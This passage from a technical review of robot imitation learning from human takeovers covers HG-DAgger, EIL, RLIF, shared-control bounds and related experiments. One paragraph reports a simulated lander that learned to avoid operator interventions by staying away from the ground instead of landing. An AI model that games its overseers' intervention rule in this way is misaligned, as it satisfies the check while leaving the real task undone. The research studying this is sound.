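### Two decisions and four policies

In the counterexample, the robot starts in state s0 and can go left or right. Going left leads to s1, where the robot again chooses between left and right. Going right from s0 leads to s2, where every action has the same result. The operator considers s1 unacceptable because some moves have costs that the operator knows and the learner does not. Whenever the robot reaches s1, the operator takes over and goes left.

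Two actions in each of two states give four possible policies. Spencer and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to each bad state and 1 to each wrong action during a takeover.

| Action at s0 | Action at s1 | Takeovers | Loss for bad states | Takeover loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Every run | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | Every run | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Never | 0 | 0 |

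Takeover-only training uses just the last column. Suppose the first learner goes left in both states. It reaches s1, the operator takes over and goes left, and the dataset gains one label, "left at s1". The learner already goes left there, so its takeover loss is 0. Retraining has no loss to reduce and leaves the learner unchanged, so every later run repeats the first. Regret is 0 in every round and the best loss in hindsight is also 0, so Corollary 2 holds with 0 on both sides, even though the operator has to take over on every run.

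The learner makes its mistake at s0, but the takeover begins one step later, at s1, so no number of takeovers produces a label for s0.

Under DAgger, the expert labels s0 as well. The first run then yields two labels, "right at s0" and "left at s1". The policy that goes left in both states matches only the second label, while the policy that goes right at s0 and left at s1 matches both. The second learner therefore goes right at s0 and never reaches s1 again.

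### Starting from demonstrations

The learner in the counterexample trains only on takeovers, whereas the algorithm in *HG-DAgger* starts from ordinary demonstrations and keeps them in the dataset. A single demonstration would supply the missing label before the first takeover, because the operator starts at s0 and goes right. A learner that stores a separate action for each state would copy that label and never need a takeover. The counterexample therefore shows a flaw in takeover-only training but does not refute HG-DAgger as published. *HG-DAgger* gives a different reason for the demonstrations, which is that an untrained learner would collect labels in states it will not visit once it has learned the task.

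Demonstrations prevent the failure if they cover the states where the learner would make its decisive mistakes, and if the learner can fit both the demonstrations and the takeovers at once. Otherwise, the failure can still occur.

Suppose one run in 50 starts from an unusual position, with its own version of the choice at s0. Twenty demonstrations all miss this position with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. The learner then has to guess. If it guesses wrong, the takeovers label only the states after the mistake, so the operator has to step in on 2 per cent of runs indefinitely. On a real robot, covariate shift often creates the uncovered states. The learner drifts into states that the operator still tolerates and makes the decisive mistake there. Adding demonstrations guarantees only cloning's quadratic bound.

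A limited policy class can bring the failure back even when the demonstrations cover s0. Suppose the learner can represent only "always left" and "always right", and starts with ten demonstrations, each labelled "right at s0". The first learner goes right, but on one run in ten the robot slips into s1, where the operator takes over and adds the label "left at s1". After 11 takeovers, or about 110 runs, the left labels outnumber the right ones and retraining switches the learner to "always left". Every run then passes through s1 and adds another left label, so the takeover rate rises from 10 to 100 per cent. Under DAgger, the same 110 runs would have added 110 right labels at s0, and the learner would have kept going right.

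A large neural network can represent both actions, but it can still perform worse when recovery data outweigh demonstrations. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) reports that training a box-folding policy on takeovers alone made it worse. The researchers had recorded the demonstrations inside a cage and the takeovers without one, and they attribute part of the problem to the policy exploiting this difference. A mixture of whole episodes and takeovers worked better than either alone. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports using equal numbers of demonstration and correction trajectories so that the policy learns to recover without forgetting what it could already do.

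In *ReIL*, Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022) say that HG-DAgger and a related method, Intervention Weighted Regression, characteristically deteriorate in performance. Forgetting is one possible cause. *Compliant Residual DAgger* warns that frequent updates on small batches of new corrections can make a network forget, and lists retraining on all the corrections as a common solution.

What an algorithm can learn from demonstrations also depends on the task. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) divides imitation problems into three regimes by the amount of covariate shift. According to Spencer's summary, plain cloning works in the easy regime, while in the hard one the algorithm must query the expert everywhere, as DAgger does. In the middle regime, other methods can work with fewer samples than cloning.

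### Learning from what the operator leaves alone

EIL gets information about s0 without asking the operator for any more labels. It divides each run according to when the takeover happened:

- Steps well before the takeover count as good enough. If there was no takeover, the whole run does.
- The last few steps before the takeover count as bad. The designer can also count the first steps of the takeover as bad, since the robot may still be in trouble.
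- All steps of the takeover count as demonstrations for the learner to copy.

To use these labels, the learner gives every action a score, written q(s, a), and picks the action with the lowest score. Unlike the expected cost Q* in the recoverability condition, q does not predict what will happen later. It only has to put good-enough actions at or below a threshold B and bad ones above it, and to rank the operator's action lowest during a takeover. Spencer and colleagues turn these requirements into three losses:

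good enough: max(0, q(s, a) − B)

bad: max(0, B − q(s, a))

takeover: the sum over other actions a′ of max(0, q(s, a) − q(s, a′))

The first two losses make up the bounds loss, ℓ_B, which comes from the timing of takeovers. The third, ℓ_C, comes from the operator's actions during takeovers. EIL minimises ℓ_B + λℓ_C on all the data collected so far, where λ sets the weight of those actions. If the scores are linear in the learner's parameters, all three losses are convex, which brings retraining back within the online learning framework behind DAgger's proof.

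Published reviews of the conference abstract by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues raise a possible problem with the ranking. An operator who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right gives contradictory instructions about which action should score lower. The convex loss can accommodate this, because equal scores for left and right satisfy both instructions as long as driving straight ahead scores higher.

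*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also learns from the steps without a takeover, but does so by modelling how the operator decides when to intervene.

### Ending the run at the first takeover

The analysis of EIL treats the state where a takeover begins as the end of the run. Formally, the robot stays in that state until step T, so a learner that leaves the good-enough region at step 50 of 200 counts as outside it for the remaining 150 steps.

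This removes the need for Lemma 4.1, the step in DAgger's proof that bounds the distance between the rollout's states and the learner's own. The learner chooses every action before the first takeover, so if every run ends there, the recorded states are exactly those the learner visits on its own.

*RaC* (2025) describes a practical counterpart, in which data collection stops once the operator finishes a takeover. In a simulated task, performance improved more with additional data under this rule than under HG-DAgger's, which lets the learner continue after the takeover. The paper attributes this to the states that follow a takeover, which depend on both the operator and the learner and so differ from those the learner reaches alone.

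Theorem 1 in the EIL paper states that, for any loss ℓ, at least one learner in the sequence has an average loss on its own states of at most

ε_N + γ_N.

The proof is the argument for DAgger's Theorem 4.1 without the lemma, so the bound has no term for the expert's share of control.

Corollary 1 applies the theorem to ℓ_B alone, so in principle EIL can learn from an emergency stop button, with no demonstrations of how to recover. Corollary 3 applies the theorem to the full loss, ℓ_B + λℓ_C, and bounds the sum. Neither term can be negative, so the same learner has a small loss on both, whereas Corollary 2 bounds only the takeover loss.

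### From a small loss to time outside the region

Spencer and colleagues want to limit the share of time the learner spends outside the good-enough region. The counterexample's table measures this directly, counting 1 for each bad state, but the losses in the theorem measure whether the scores put good and bad steps on the correct sides of the threshold.

A learner can do this perfectly and still trigger a takeover on every run. Suppose B = 0 and the learner scores left as 1 and right as 2 in both s0 and s1. It rates both actions as bad and goes left because 1 is lower. The operator takes over at s1, and EIL labels the move left as bad, which already matches the learner's score. The learner also ranks the operator's action correctly at s1. All its losses are therefore 0, and because it never tries going right, it never gets data showing that right is good.

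EIL avoids this failure if the learner's initial scores for untried actions are optimistic. With scores of −2 for left and −1 for right, the learner again goes left, but the bad label at s0 now incurs a loss of 2. Retraining raises the score for left to at least 0. If the score for right stays at −1, the next learner goes right.

An extra condition turns the theorem into the intended guarantee. In every state it reaches, the learner must rate its chosen action as good by some margin m, so that q(s, a) ≤ B − m. Each step outside the region then incurs a loss of at least m, and therefore

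share of steps outside the region ≤ (ε_N + γ_N)/m.

If ε_N + γ_N is 0.002 and m is 0.1, the share is at most 2 per cent, or 4 steps in a task of 200. EIL does not enforce this condition.

The condition also rules out a trivial solution. With B = 0 and linear scores, a learner whose weights are all zero has zero loss on any dataset, even though it gives every action the same score. The fast regret rate for follow-the-leader requires strong convexity, which these losses lack. A quadratic penalty on the weights is the usual way to add it, but with the losses as printed, the penalty would make the trivial solution the only optimum. Building a margin into the losses would remove the trivial solution, but not the pessimistic learner that rates both actions as bad.

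The guarantee also depends on how far back the bad labels reach. In the counterexample, the operator takes over at s1. If EIL labelled only that last state as bad, it would label going left at s0 as good enough and reinforce the mistake, whereas HG-DAgger would have no label at s0. The designer therefore has to guess how many steps separate the decisive error from the takeover. According to Spencer and colleagues, a poor guess gradually lowers performance to about the level of HG-DAgger. One conference reviewer doubted that real operators would take over as soon as the robot left the region, and delayed takeovers make the right number of steps harder to choose.

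There is some evidence that the steps before a takeover are worth separating from the rest. In the *Compliant Residual DAgger* experiments, a training scheme that sampled more heavily from the moments just before a correction lowered the success rate, because most of those samples showed the robot starting to fail.

### Good enough for the operator

Even with the extra condition, EIL does not recover DAgger's bound on disagreement with the expert, because the operator gives no action labels inside the good-enough region and the learner may act quite differently from the expert there. Spencer and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that a policy can be optimal everywhere only if the expert gives labels everywhere, and that many users would settle for a robot that does not need rescuing.

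Whether such a robot does its job depends on what the operator considers unacceptable. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a lunar lander and an operator who takes over only when it descends too fast near the ground. Under a method that rewards the learner only for avoiding takeovers, the lander learned to stay away from the ground, so it satisfied the operator's rule without landing.

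Pronovost and colleagues prove that avoiding takeovers is enough when all the policies that trigger the fewest possible takeovers perform about equally well on the real task, since it then does not matter which one the algorithm finds. But if at least two of these policies differ in the states they visit or the actions they take there, no fixed rule for choosing among them is best for every task. An operator who objects to every departure from a single optimal policy leaves only that policy, while one who objects only to a single bad action may leave many.

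Their own method favours policies close to a prior one, such as a policy cloned from demonstrations. Demonstrations thus help in a second way, by indicating what the task is. EIL's takeover labels also give some of this information, but only about how to act after something has gone wrong.

### Experiments with a scale-model car

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. At each step the car chooses among 64 candidate paths, each about three metres long, executes the first command of the chosen path, and plans again. A path's score depends on whether it crosses a boundary, how sharply it curves, and how far it is from the nearest obstacle and from a reference route. These four features and a constant give the learner only five weights to fit. The researchers labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, matching the length of the planned paths.

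All methods started with the same poor weights and one full demonstration. The table gives the results for a sharp right turn with a human operator. The sample counts are the amount of data each method needed before it consistently avoided collisions. The researchers measured jerkiness, the amount of change in the steering angle, and distance from obstacles after 24 runs of 70 steps.

| Method | Operator samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance from obstacles |
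|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 8 runs, compared with 16 for EIL, and needed 28 per cent fewer operator samples. It thus avoided the permanent failure in the counterexample. The learner had one demonstration, and it applied the same five weights in every state. A label from a takeover could therefore change how the car steered before it got into trouble, whereas in the counterexample a label at s1 has no effect at s0.

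EIL's advantage over HG-DAgger was smoother driving. HG-DAgger's final policy weaved, and its jerkiness was about 60 per cent higher. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's training data, which consisted largely of abrupt corrections, whereas EIL also learned from the smooth driving in which the operator did not intervene. Cloning was the smoothest but never learned to avoid collisions.

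The researchers had told the operator to judge both collisions and jerkiness, so a weaving policy might well have kept triggering takeovers, as Corollary 2 allows. The table has no error bars and omits the takeover rate of the finished policies, which would have tested this directly. One conference reviewer thought the comparison might be unfair because HG-DAgger had used half as many samples as EIL. That objection does not apply to the jerkiness figures, which come from policies trained for the same number of runs.

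In simulation, the operator was a program that used the learner's scoring formula with hand-tuned weights. EIL had the lowest error for a given number of samples, both in a straight hallway and at the corner. HG-DAgger did about as well as DAgger for the same total number of samples, and better for the same number of expert labels. The researchers measured error on a fixed set of states, which makes the methods easy to compare but does not show how often each learner would leave the good-enough region on its own.

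### Strict, lenient and inconsistent operators

The simulated operator took over whenever its score for the learner's action exceeded a threshold. Spencer and colleagues varied this threshold from −1 to 1 and compared the learners after 200 steps. An intermediate threshold worked best. A strict operator supplied many labels but prevented the learner from making mistakes and visiting varied states. A very lenient one hardly ever took over, so the learner got neither corrections nor demonstrations and failed to learn. Leniency also weakens the guarantee, because a larger good-enough region allows more bad driving.

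A separate experiment used a simulated racing game with three possible steering angles. The operator was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and it was inconsistent. Its scores often differed greatly between states that looked alike, so EIL labelled some bad states as good enough and some good ones as bad. At first, EIL and HG-DAgger needed fewer samples than DAgger to learn, but both then stopped improving.

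For EIL, contradictory labels raise ε_N, the loss of the best policy in hindsight. More rounds reduce regret but cannot bring the bound below ε_N. HG-DAgger does not use the good and bad labels, so contradictions in them cannot explain its ceiling. An erratic operator also determines which states get takeover labels, which could affect both methods. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that interactive imitation methods work well only if the expert intervenes consistently.

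### Later comparisons

EIL did badly in a later driving test by other researchers. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) trained several methods for 10,000 steps each in a driving simulator with human operators. The EIL policy succeeded in 1 per cent of test drives, even though the operator had been in control for 69 per cent of its training steps. Intervention Weighted Regression, which imitates the operator without EIL's good and bad labels, succeeded in 23 per cent.

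With neural networks as operators, the results varied by task:

| Task | EIL | Intervention Weighted Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11% | 33% |
| Wiping a table | 53% | 51% |
| Fitting a nut | 25% | 29% |

The timing of the takeovers may have contributed to EIL's poor driving results. The operators saw a forecast of the next ten steps, so they could take over before the learner had done anything wrong. If they did, EIL would have labelled some good steps as bad.

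Cai and colleagues' method also extends the operator's feedback beyond the takeover, but forwards in time. It predicts where the learner was heading and assumes that the operator's correction would also have been right in the next few predicted states. Their bound on the learner's shortfall includes the distance between the states in the resulting dataset and those the learner visits alone, so covariate shift is still part of the guarantee. Predicting further ahead can reduce this distance but makes the assumed corrections less accurate. In the driving task, predicting four steps ahead worked best, and the method reached a 76 per cent success rate with human operators.

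## Bounds from how often the operator takes over, 2023 to 2026

Expert Intervention Learning avoids the mismatch between supervised and unsupervised driving by ending each run at the first takeover. Another approach keeps the whole run and bounds the mismatch using the amount of operator control. Takeovers are easy to log, but the available bounds also depend on which of the learner's actions the operator lets pass, so a designer cannot use these bounds to predict the learner's unsupervised performance from takeover records alone.

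### Disagreement during takeovers

In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) analysed a learner that shares control with a teacher. Their teacher is a trained policy, but the analysis applies to any teacher and any gate that depends on the current state, so it also covers a human operator who fits that model. As in HG-DAgger, the rollout policy π_i follows the operator's policy π_H where g(s) = 1 and the learner π̂_i where g(s) = 0.

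The analysis replaces the fixed task length with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which is unrelated to the regret γ_N. An event t steps ahead has weight γ^t, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of T. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. Theorem 3.2 states that

‖d_i − d̂_i‖ ≤ (ωγ/(1 − γ)) · E‖π_H(·|s) − π̂_i(·|s)‖,

where E is an average over the states s of the supervised rollout. The left side is the distance between the states of that rollout and those the learner would visit alone, as in DAgger's Lemma 4.1. On the right, the disagreement in a state is the sum of absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for policies that never choose the same action. The factor ω, which the paper writes as β, is

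ω = E[g(s) ‖π_H(·|s) − π̂_i(·|s)‖] / E‖π_H(·|s) − π̂_i(·|s)‖.

ω is the share of all disagreement that occurs during takeovers. It can be much larger than the share of steps the operator drives. For example, if the operator drives 5 per cent of the steps, and disagreement averages 0.2 on those steps and 0.01 on the rest, the overall average is 0.0195. Takeovers contribute 0.01 of that, so ω is about 51 per cent.

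The corresponding bound for behavioural cloning has no factor ω and averages the disagreement over the operator's own states. If that average were also 0.0195, the bound for γ = 0.99 would be 1.93 for cloning and 0.99 for shared control. The maximum possible distance is 2.

The proof starts from a known lemma, which bounds the distance between any two policies' state distributions by γ/(1 − γ) times their average disagreement. The rollout policy and the learner differ only during takeovers, so their average disagreement is E[g(s) ‖π_H − π̂_i‖]. Xue and colleagues then rewrite this quantity as ω times the total. Without the rewriting, the theorem reads

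‖d_i − d̂_i‖ ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)) · E[g(s) ‖π_H(·|s) − π̂_i(·|s)‖].

This form suits human-gated imitation because it involves only the states that the operator labels. If both policies are deterministic and choose from a finite set of actions, the average on the right-hand side is, apart from discounting, twice the gated 0-1 loss. Retraining on takeovers has no regret on a suitable convex surrogate for that loss. If the policy class can copy the takeovers accurately, the states that the learner visits when acting alone are therefore close to those in the rollout, even though no schedule phases the operator out. The copying must be very accurate, because for γ = 0.99 the bound is informative only when the gated loss is below about 1 per cent.

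The disagreement in unlabelled states remains unbounded. In the counterexample from *Expert Intervention Learning*, the supervised and unsupervised runs visit the same states, including the bad state.

The result is weaker for real-valued actions because two deterministic policies almost never output exactly the same steering angle. Their disagreement is therefore 2 nearly everywhere, however small the difference in angle. In that case, ω equals the share of steps the operator drives, which has to be below about 1 per cent for γ = 0.99.

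### From states to returns

A further result in the paper's appendix, Theorem A.4, concerns the learner's own performance. Let J stand for expected total reward in this subsection, with at most R_max per step, and let π* be the optimal policy. Then

|J(π*) − J(π̂_i)| ≤ (ωR_max/(1 − γ)²) · E‖π_H(·|s) − π̂_i(·|s)‖ + |J(π*) − J(π_i)|.

The horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears squared, so the bound has the quadratic growth that DAgger was meant to remove, though reduced by the factor ω. With the numbers above, the term containing ω is 100 R_max, the largest return any policy could achieve.

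The last term is the shortfall of the supervised rollout, which depends on what the gate lets pass. Xue and colleagues propose a value-based gate, in which the teacher takes over when the learner's choice would lower the expected return by more than a threshold δ, assuming the teacher drives from then on. Their Theorem 3.4 shows that the rollout's return is then at most δ/(1 − γ) below the teacher's. The main text multiplies this bound by 1 − ω, but the appendix restates the theorem without that factor. The appendix's weaker version is safer, because the proof needs the share of steps the learner drives, which is not generally 1 − ω.

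A gate that reacts to any difference between the learner's and the teacher's actions would also keep the rollout close to the teacher, but it would prevent the learner from doing better. Suppose a cautious teacher always stays behind a slow car. Whenever the learner tries to overtake, the teacher takes over and follows the car again. The value-based gate lets the learner overtake if the expected return is high enough.

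### A driving experiment with weak teachers

To test the value-based gate, the researchers trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning and saved versions of high, medium and low ability as teachers. They trained learners in 100 simulated traffic scenes and tested them in 50 others, with four random seeds per method. They set the thresholds so that the teacher drove for less than 5 per cent of steps on average. They also penalised the learner for the step before each takeover.

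With all three teachers, the learner converged within 200,000 steps, and it outperformed the weaker teachers in the test scenes. Two earlier methods, EGPO and Importance Advising, did much worse with the medium and weak teachers, whose ability limited the learners' performance. The takeover rate fell quickly under the value-based gate but stayed high under EGPO, where the teacher intervenes whenever the learner's action differs from its own. EGPO did especially badly with a teacher whose actions varied little. Xue and colleagues attribute this to frequent takeovers, which widen the gap between the states in the rollout and those the learner would visit on its own.

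That explanation fits Theorem 3.2, but the researchers did not measure the gap. The theorem does not guarantee the good results either. With the researchers' setting of γ = 0.99 and a teacher who drives 5 per cent of the steps, the bound is informative only when disagreement during takeovers averages less than about 0.4 out of 2. The learner also received a reward on every step, which takeover-only training does not provide.

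### Guarantees for the supervised robot

Several later papers use the same analysis but guarantee the performance of the shared system rather than of the learner alone. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) restates Theorem 3.2 as a lemma, and its main theorem concerns a mixture of two learned driving policies. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies highway lane changes in which a teacher takes over for the rest of the run once the safety cost is too high. It shows that the rollout's return differs from the teacher's by at most an amount proportional to 1 − ω.

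More takeovers improve that guarantee, but Theorem 3.2 needs fewer. If the operator drives all the time, the rollout performs exactly as well as the operator but provides no evidence about the learner. Without any takeovers, the rollout is the learner's own run, which may be far worse than the operator's.

A guarantee for the mixture is enough when supervision continues after training. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual roles, so that a program takes over from a human pilot when its action is better for every goal the pilot might have. The paper's theorem covers the combined system, which is what the pilot would use. For a robot that will eventually run without supervision, the guarantee has to cover the learner alone. The bound by Cai and colleagues does, but it includes terms for label quality and optimisation error as well as the distance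 between state distributions.

### A bound for the learner alone

Counting runs with a takeover, instead of steps, gives a simpler bound. The derivation below combines two standard arguments and is not a published theorem. Tasks again have a fixed length T and a cost between 0 and 1 per step, so J is again an expected total cost. Let p_i be the probability that the operator takes over at least once during a supervised run of learner π̂_i.

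Pair each supervised run with an unsupervised one that has the same starting state and the same random events. The two runs are identical until the first takeover. If there is no takeover, they have the same cost. Otherwise their costs differ by at most T, so

J(π̂_i) ≤ J(π_i) + p_i T.

DAgger's 2Tβ_i lemma uses the same reasoning but replaces p_i with the probability that the coin selects the expert at least once. The p_i bound holds even though a human gate makes the runs without takeovers a biased sample, because it assumes the worst case for every other run.

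The remaining step compares the supervised rollout with the operator. Write Q_H for the expected cost Q* from the recoverability condition, with the operator as the expert. Suppose every learner action that the operator lets pass satisfies

Q_H(s, a) − Q_H(s, π_H(s)) ≤ δ.

The chain of hybrid runs behind DAgger's recoverability theorem then applies. Each step that the learner drives adds at most δ, and steps that the operator drives add nothing, so J(π_i) ≤ J(π_H) + δT. Together, the two inequalities give

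J(π̂_i) ≤ J(π_H) + δT + p_i T.

This bound doesn't depend on the policy class, the training loss or the number of rounds. Harmless differences between the learner's and operator's actions don't increase δ, because it measures cost rather than disagreement. However, δ must account for every learner action the robot executes, including mistakes just before a late takeover.

The term p_i T overestimates the effect of takeovers that come late in the run, since a first takeover with 50 steps left can change the cost by at most 50. A designer who logs when takeovers begin can therefore replace p_i T with the average number of steps left at the first takeover, counting zero for runs without one.

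The closest published argument is in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021). It compares the original task with a version that ends at the first takeover, and bounds the difference in the learner's return by the chance of a takeover multiplied by a factor that grows with the horizon.

### Testing a finished policy

With T = 200, δ = 0.001 and p_i = 5 per cent, the learner's expected cost exceeds the operator's by at most 0.2 + 10 = 10.2, out of a possible 200. In practice the designer has to estimate p_i from supervised runs. After n independent runs without a takeover, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on p_i is the value at which (1 − p_i)^n = 0.05, which is just under 3 per cent for n = 100.

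| Supervised runs | Upper limit on p_i | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 with a takeover out of 100 | 10.2% | 20.7 |
| None out of 100 | 2.95% | 6.1 |
| None out of 600 | 0.50% | 1.2 |
| None out of 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.4 |

Most of the bound comes from uncertainty about rare takeovers. Even after 100 flawless runs, p_i T contributes 5.9 and the operator's tolerance contributes 0.2. The two become equal after about 3,000 such runs.

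The limits also assume that the designer chose the learner before the test and did not retrain it during the test. Suppose a team tests 20 successive learners on 100 runs each, and each learner has a true takeover probability of 3 per cent. Each has about a 5 per cent chance of passing without a takeover, so the chance that at least one passes is about 62 per cent. For the limits to hold across all 20 tests together, the limit for each learner would have to be 5.8 per cent. The test runs must also cover the same range of starting positions and conditions as deployment.

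The bound can certify a learner that has already stopped triggering takeovers, but it does not show that training will produce one. In the counterexample where takeovers never stop, p_i stays at 1 and the bound exceeds the largest possible cost. Low regret on takeover labels does not change this, because p_i does not appear in the training loss.

Wagener and colleagues include takeovers in the training objective. A backup policy takes over when the learner proposes an action that raises the estimated risk of failure by more than a threshold η. The learner is then trained with reinforcement learning as if the takeover ended the run, with an added penalty. An optimal policy for this modified task never triggers a takeover, as long as every state with a forbidden action also has a permitted one.

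Their main theorem applies after training, with the backup policy switched off. If the learner is within ε of optimal on the modified task and the risk estimates are conservative, its chance of failure is at most the backup policy's estimated chance plus η/(1 − γ) + ε. The threshold η has a role similar to δ. The theorem assumes that reinforcement learning finds such a policy, so it does not guarantee success either. But the objective at least rewards the learner for avoiding takeovers.

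### Operators who miss mistakes

A low takeover rate is good evidence only if the operator is paying attention. If the operator looks away for the whole test, all 100 runs will be free of takeovers, whatever the learner does. The upper limit on p_i is still just under 3 per cent, but there is no longer any reason to believe δ is 0.001. If the operator lets everything pass, δ can be as large as the recoverability u. With u = 2 and T = 200, δT can reach 400, which is twice the largest possible cost, so the test gives no useful bound.

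Estimating δ requires information that takeover logs lack about the steps on which the operator did nothing. A second person could provide it, for instance, by reviewing a random sample of those steps. An average is enough, because the hybrid argument adds up expected costs over the run, but rare misses can dominate that average. If permitted actions cost an extra 0.001 on 99 per cent of steps and an extra 2 on the remaining 1 per cent, δT is about 4.2, compared with 0.2 if the extra cost were 0.001 on every step.

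Mistakes that the operator misses also limit safety during training. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) bounds the expected discounted number of failures under supervision, using κ for the largest chance that the operator fails to intervene when the learner proposes an unsafe action. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* restates the result with κ contributing κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 and κ = 1 per cent, this term contributes one failure to the bound, even if the operator never makes a mistake while driving. This bound, too, applies only while the robot is supervised.

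### Recovery segments as a restricted DAgger step

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated walking robots, makes the link to DAgger explicit. A separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region around its upright pose, and the designer widens this region during training. The learner trains by reinforcement learning on its own steps and imitates the recovery controller only on segments where the controller brought the robot back into the region.

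Under Proposition 10, if the learner imitates all recovery segments, including failed ones, the imitation loss becomes ordinary cloning on the recovery data. Collecting and fitting those data then amounts to a DAgger step in which the expert labels only the states under its control. HG-DAgger also collects labels only while the expert is in control, but the operator's judgement determines when that is, rather than a measured distance from the upright pose.

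The proposition shows that the two training steps are equivalent but does not bound regret or the learner's performance. DAgger's no-regret argument would not apply directly, because SafeExplorer fits each update to the latest rollouts rather than to an aggregated dataset.

Theorem 4 shows that the learner's returns with and without recovery differ by at most 2r_max b/(1 − γ)². Here r_max is the largest reward or penalty per step, and b (β in the paper) is the discounted share of time the learner would spend outside the safe region if it ran alone. For γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if b is below 1 per cent.

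During training, the researchers can observe how often the recovery controller is active, but not b. Suppose a robot leaves the region halfway through a run of 1,000 steps and the controller brings it back in 10. Recovery is active for 1 per cent of the run, but without it the robot might have spent the second half on the ground. Daneshmand and colleagues explain that the standard method of bounding b from the observed recovery rate gives a limit above 1, which is useless because b is a share and can't exceed 1 anyway. They leave a certified bound as an open problem.

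Counting the runs in which recovery is triggered does give an observable limit on b. By the pairing argument above, the learner would leave a fixed region on exactly those runs, so b cannot exceed the chance of at least one recovery. This limit is useful only once recoveries are rare, and early in training these robots routinely leave the region.

In simulation, the researchers could test the trained policy with recovery switched off. On the four-legged Ant robot, where 8.7 per cent of recoveries ended in a fall, the policy earned an average reward of 3,124 with 90 falls in this test, while the next-best variant of the method earned 1,215 with 460 falls. The filter on failed recoveries appears to matter here, since training with it reached the researchers' success threshold on all ten random seeds, compared with at most two for the variants without it. On another four-legged robot, the Go1,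 recovery was still active on about 5 per cent of steps late in training, and the policy earned less with recovery off.

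## Bounds from how well takeovers pick out bad actions, 2023 to 2026

The takeover-rate bound uses takeovers only to count the runs in which the operator stepped in. The timing of takeovers also gives information about the learner's actions, because operators usually step in after the learner makes a mistake. If takeovers follow bad actions more often than good ones, a learner can improve by avoiding takeovers, even when the operator drives poorly. The guarantee then depends on how reliably the operator tells bad actions from good ones.

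### Takeovers as penalties

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a training method called Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback. Their motivating example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A learner that imitates the driver learns to brake at the last moment, but it should learn to avoid such situations.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over a run. In RLIF, the reward is −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, so nobody has to write a reward function for the task. The operator can take control for a few steps and then hand it back. The learner retrains on every step from every round, whether the policy or the operator was in control. Luo and colleagues used RLPD, an existing algorithm that can learn from data collected by other policies.

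In the counterexample from *Expert Intervention Learning*, takeover-only training never gets a label for the learner's mistake, going left at s0. RLIF penalizes exactly that move. If the takeover came ten steps later, reinforcement learning would still pass the penalty back to that move, at 0.90 of its full weight with a discount factor of 0.99. RLIF also does not require, as EIL does, that the designer guess how many steps before a takeover were bad. But like EIL, RLIF has to try going right before it can learn that going right is safe.

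The best place for the penalty is less obvious on a real robot. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid manipulation, separates the start of a takeover, when the operator is still adapting to the robot, from the recovery that follows, and normally places the penalty after the adaptation phase. On a whiteboard-erasing task, in a version of the method that looks further ahead than usual, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover cut the success rate from 65 to 50 per cent. The paper attributes the drop to the learner treating the operator's adaptation movements as part of the recovery. ROVE uses takeover data differently from RLIF, so this is not a direct test of RLIF's choice.

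### A model of the operator's judgement

Any proof about RLIF has to specify when the operator takes over. Luo and colleagues model the operator's control separately from the operator's judgement. The policy π_H represents the control, and a reference value function Q_ref(s, a) represents the judgement. Q_ref(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and then following a reference policy π_ref. The operator's judgement may be much better than their control, as when someone can see that a robot arm is about to miss its target but could not steer it there.

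The chance of a takeover in state s is

ρ if Q_ref(s, π_H(s)) > Q_ref(s, π̂(s)) + δ, and 1 − ρ otherwise.

The operator objects if the learner's action is worse than their own by more than δ. The theory requires ρ (β in the paper) to be above one half, and the simulations set it to about 0.95. At 0.95, the operator catches 95 per cent of bad actions but also takes over on 5 per cent of the steps where the learner's action is acceptable.

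Needless takeovers at this rate would make the takeover-rate bound useless. Even a flawless learner would get through 200 steps without a takeover only about once in 28,500 runs, so p_i would be practically 1. RLIF is less affected because needless takeovers are equally likely for all acceptable actions. An acceptable action has a 5 per cent chance of a penalty and a bad one has a 95 per cent chance, so the learner with the fewest penalties avoids bad actions. At ρ = 0.55 the chances are 45 and 55 per cent, so bad actions are still penalised more often, but the learner needs far more data to detect the difference.

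Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not behave exactly like this, so they also tried RLIF with a human operator.

### The guarantee

Let V(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π on the real task, with between 0 and 1 per step. For a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100. Let π* be the best policy for the task and π̃ the policy that incurs the fewest takeover penalties. Theorem 6.3 in the RLIF paper states that

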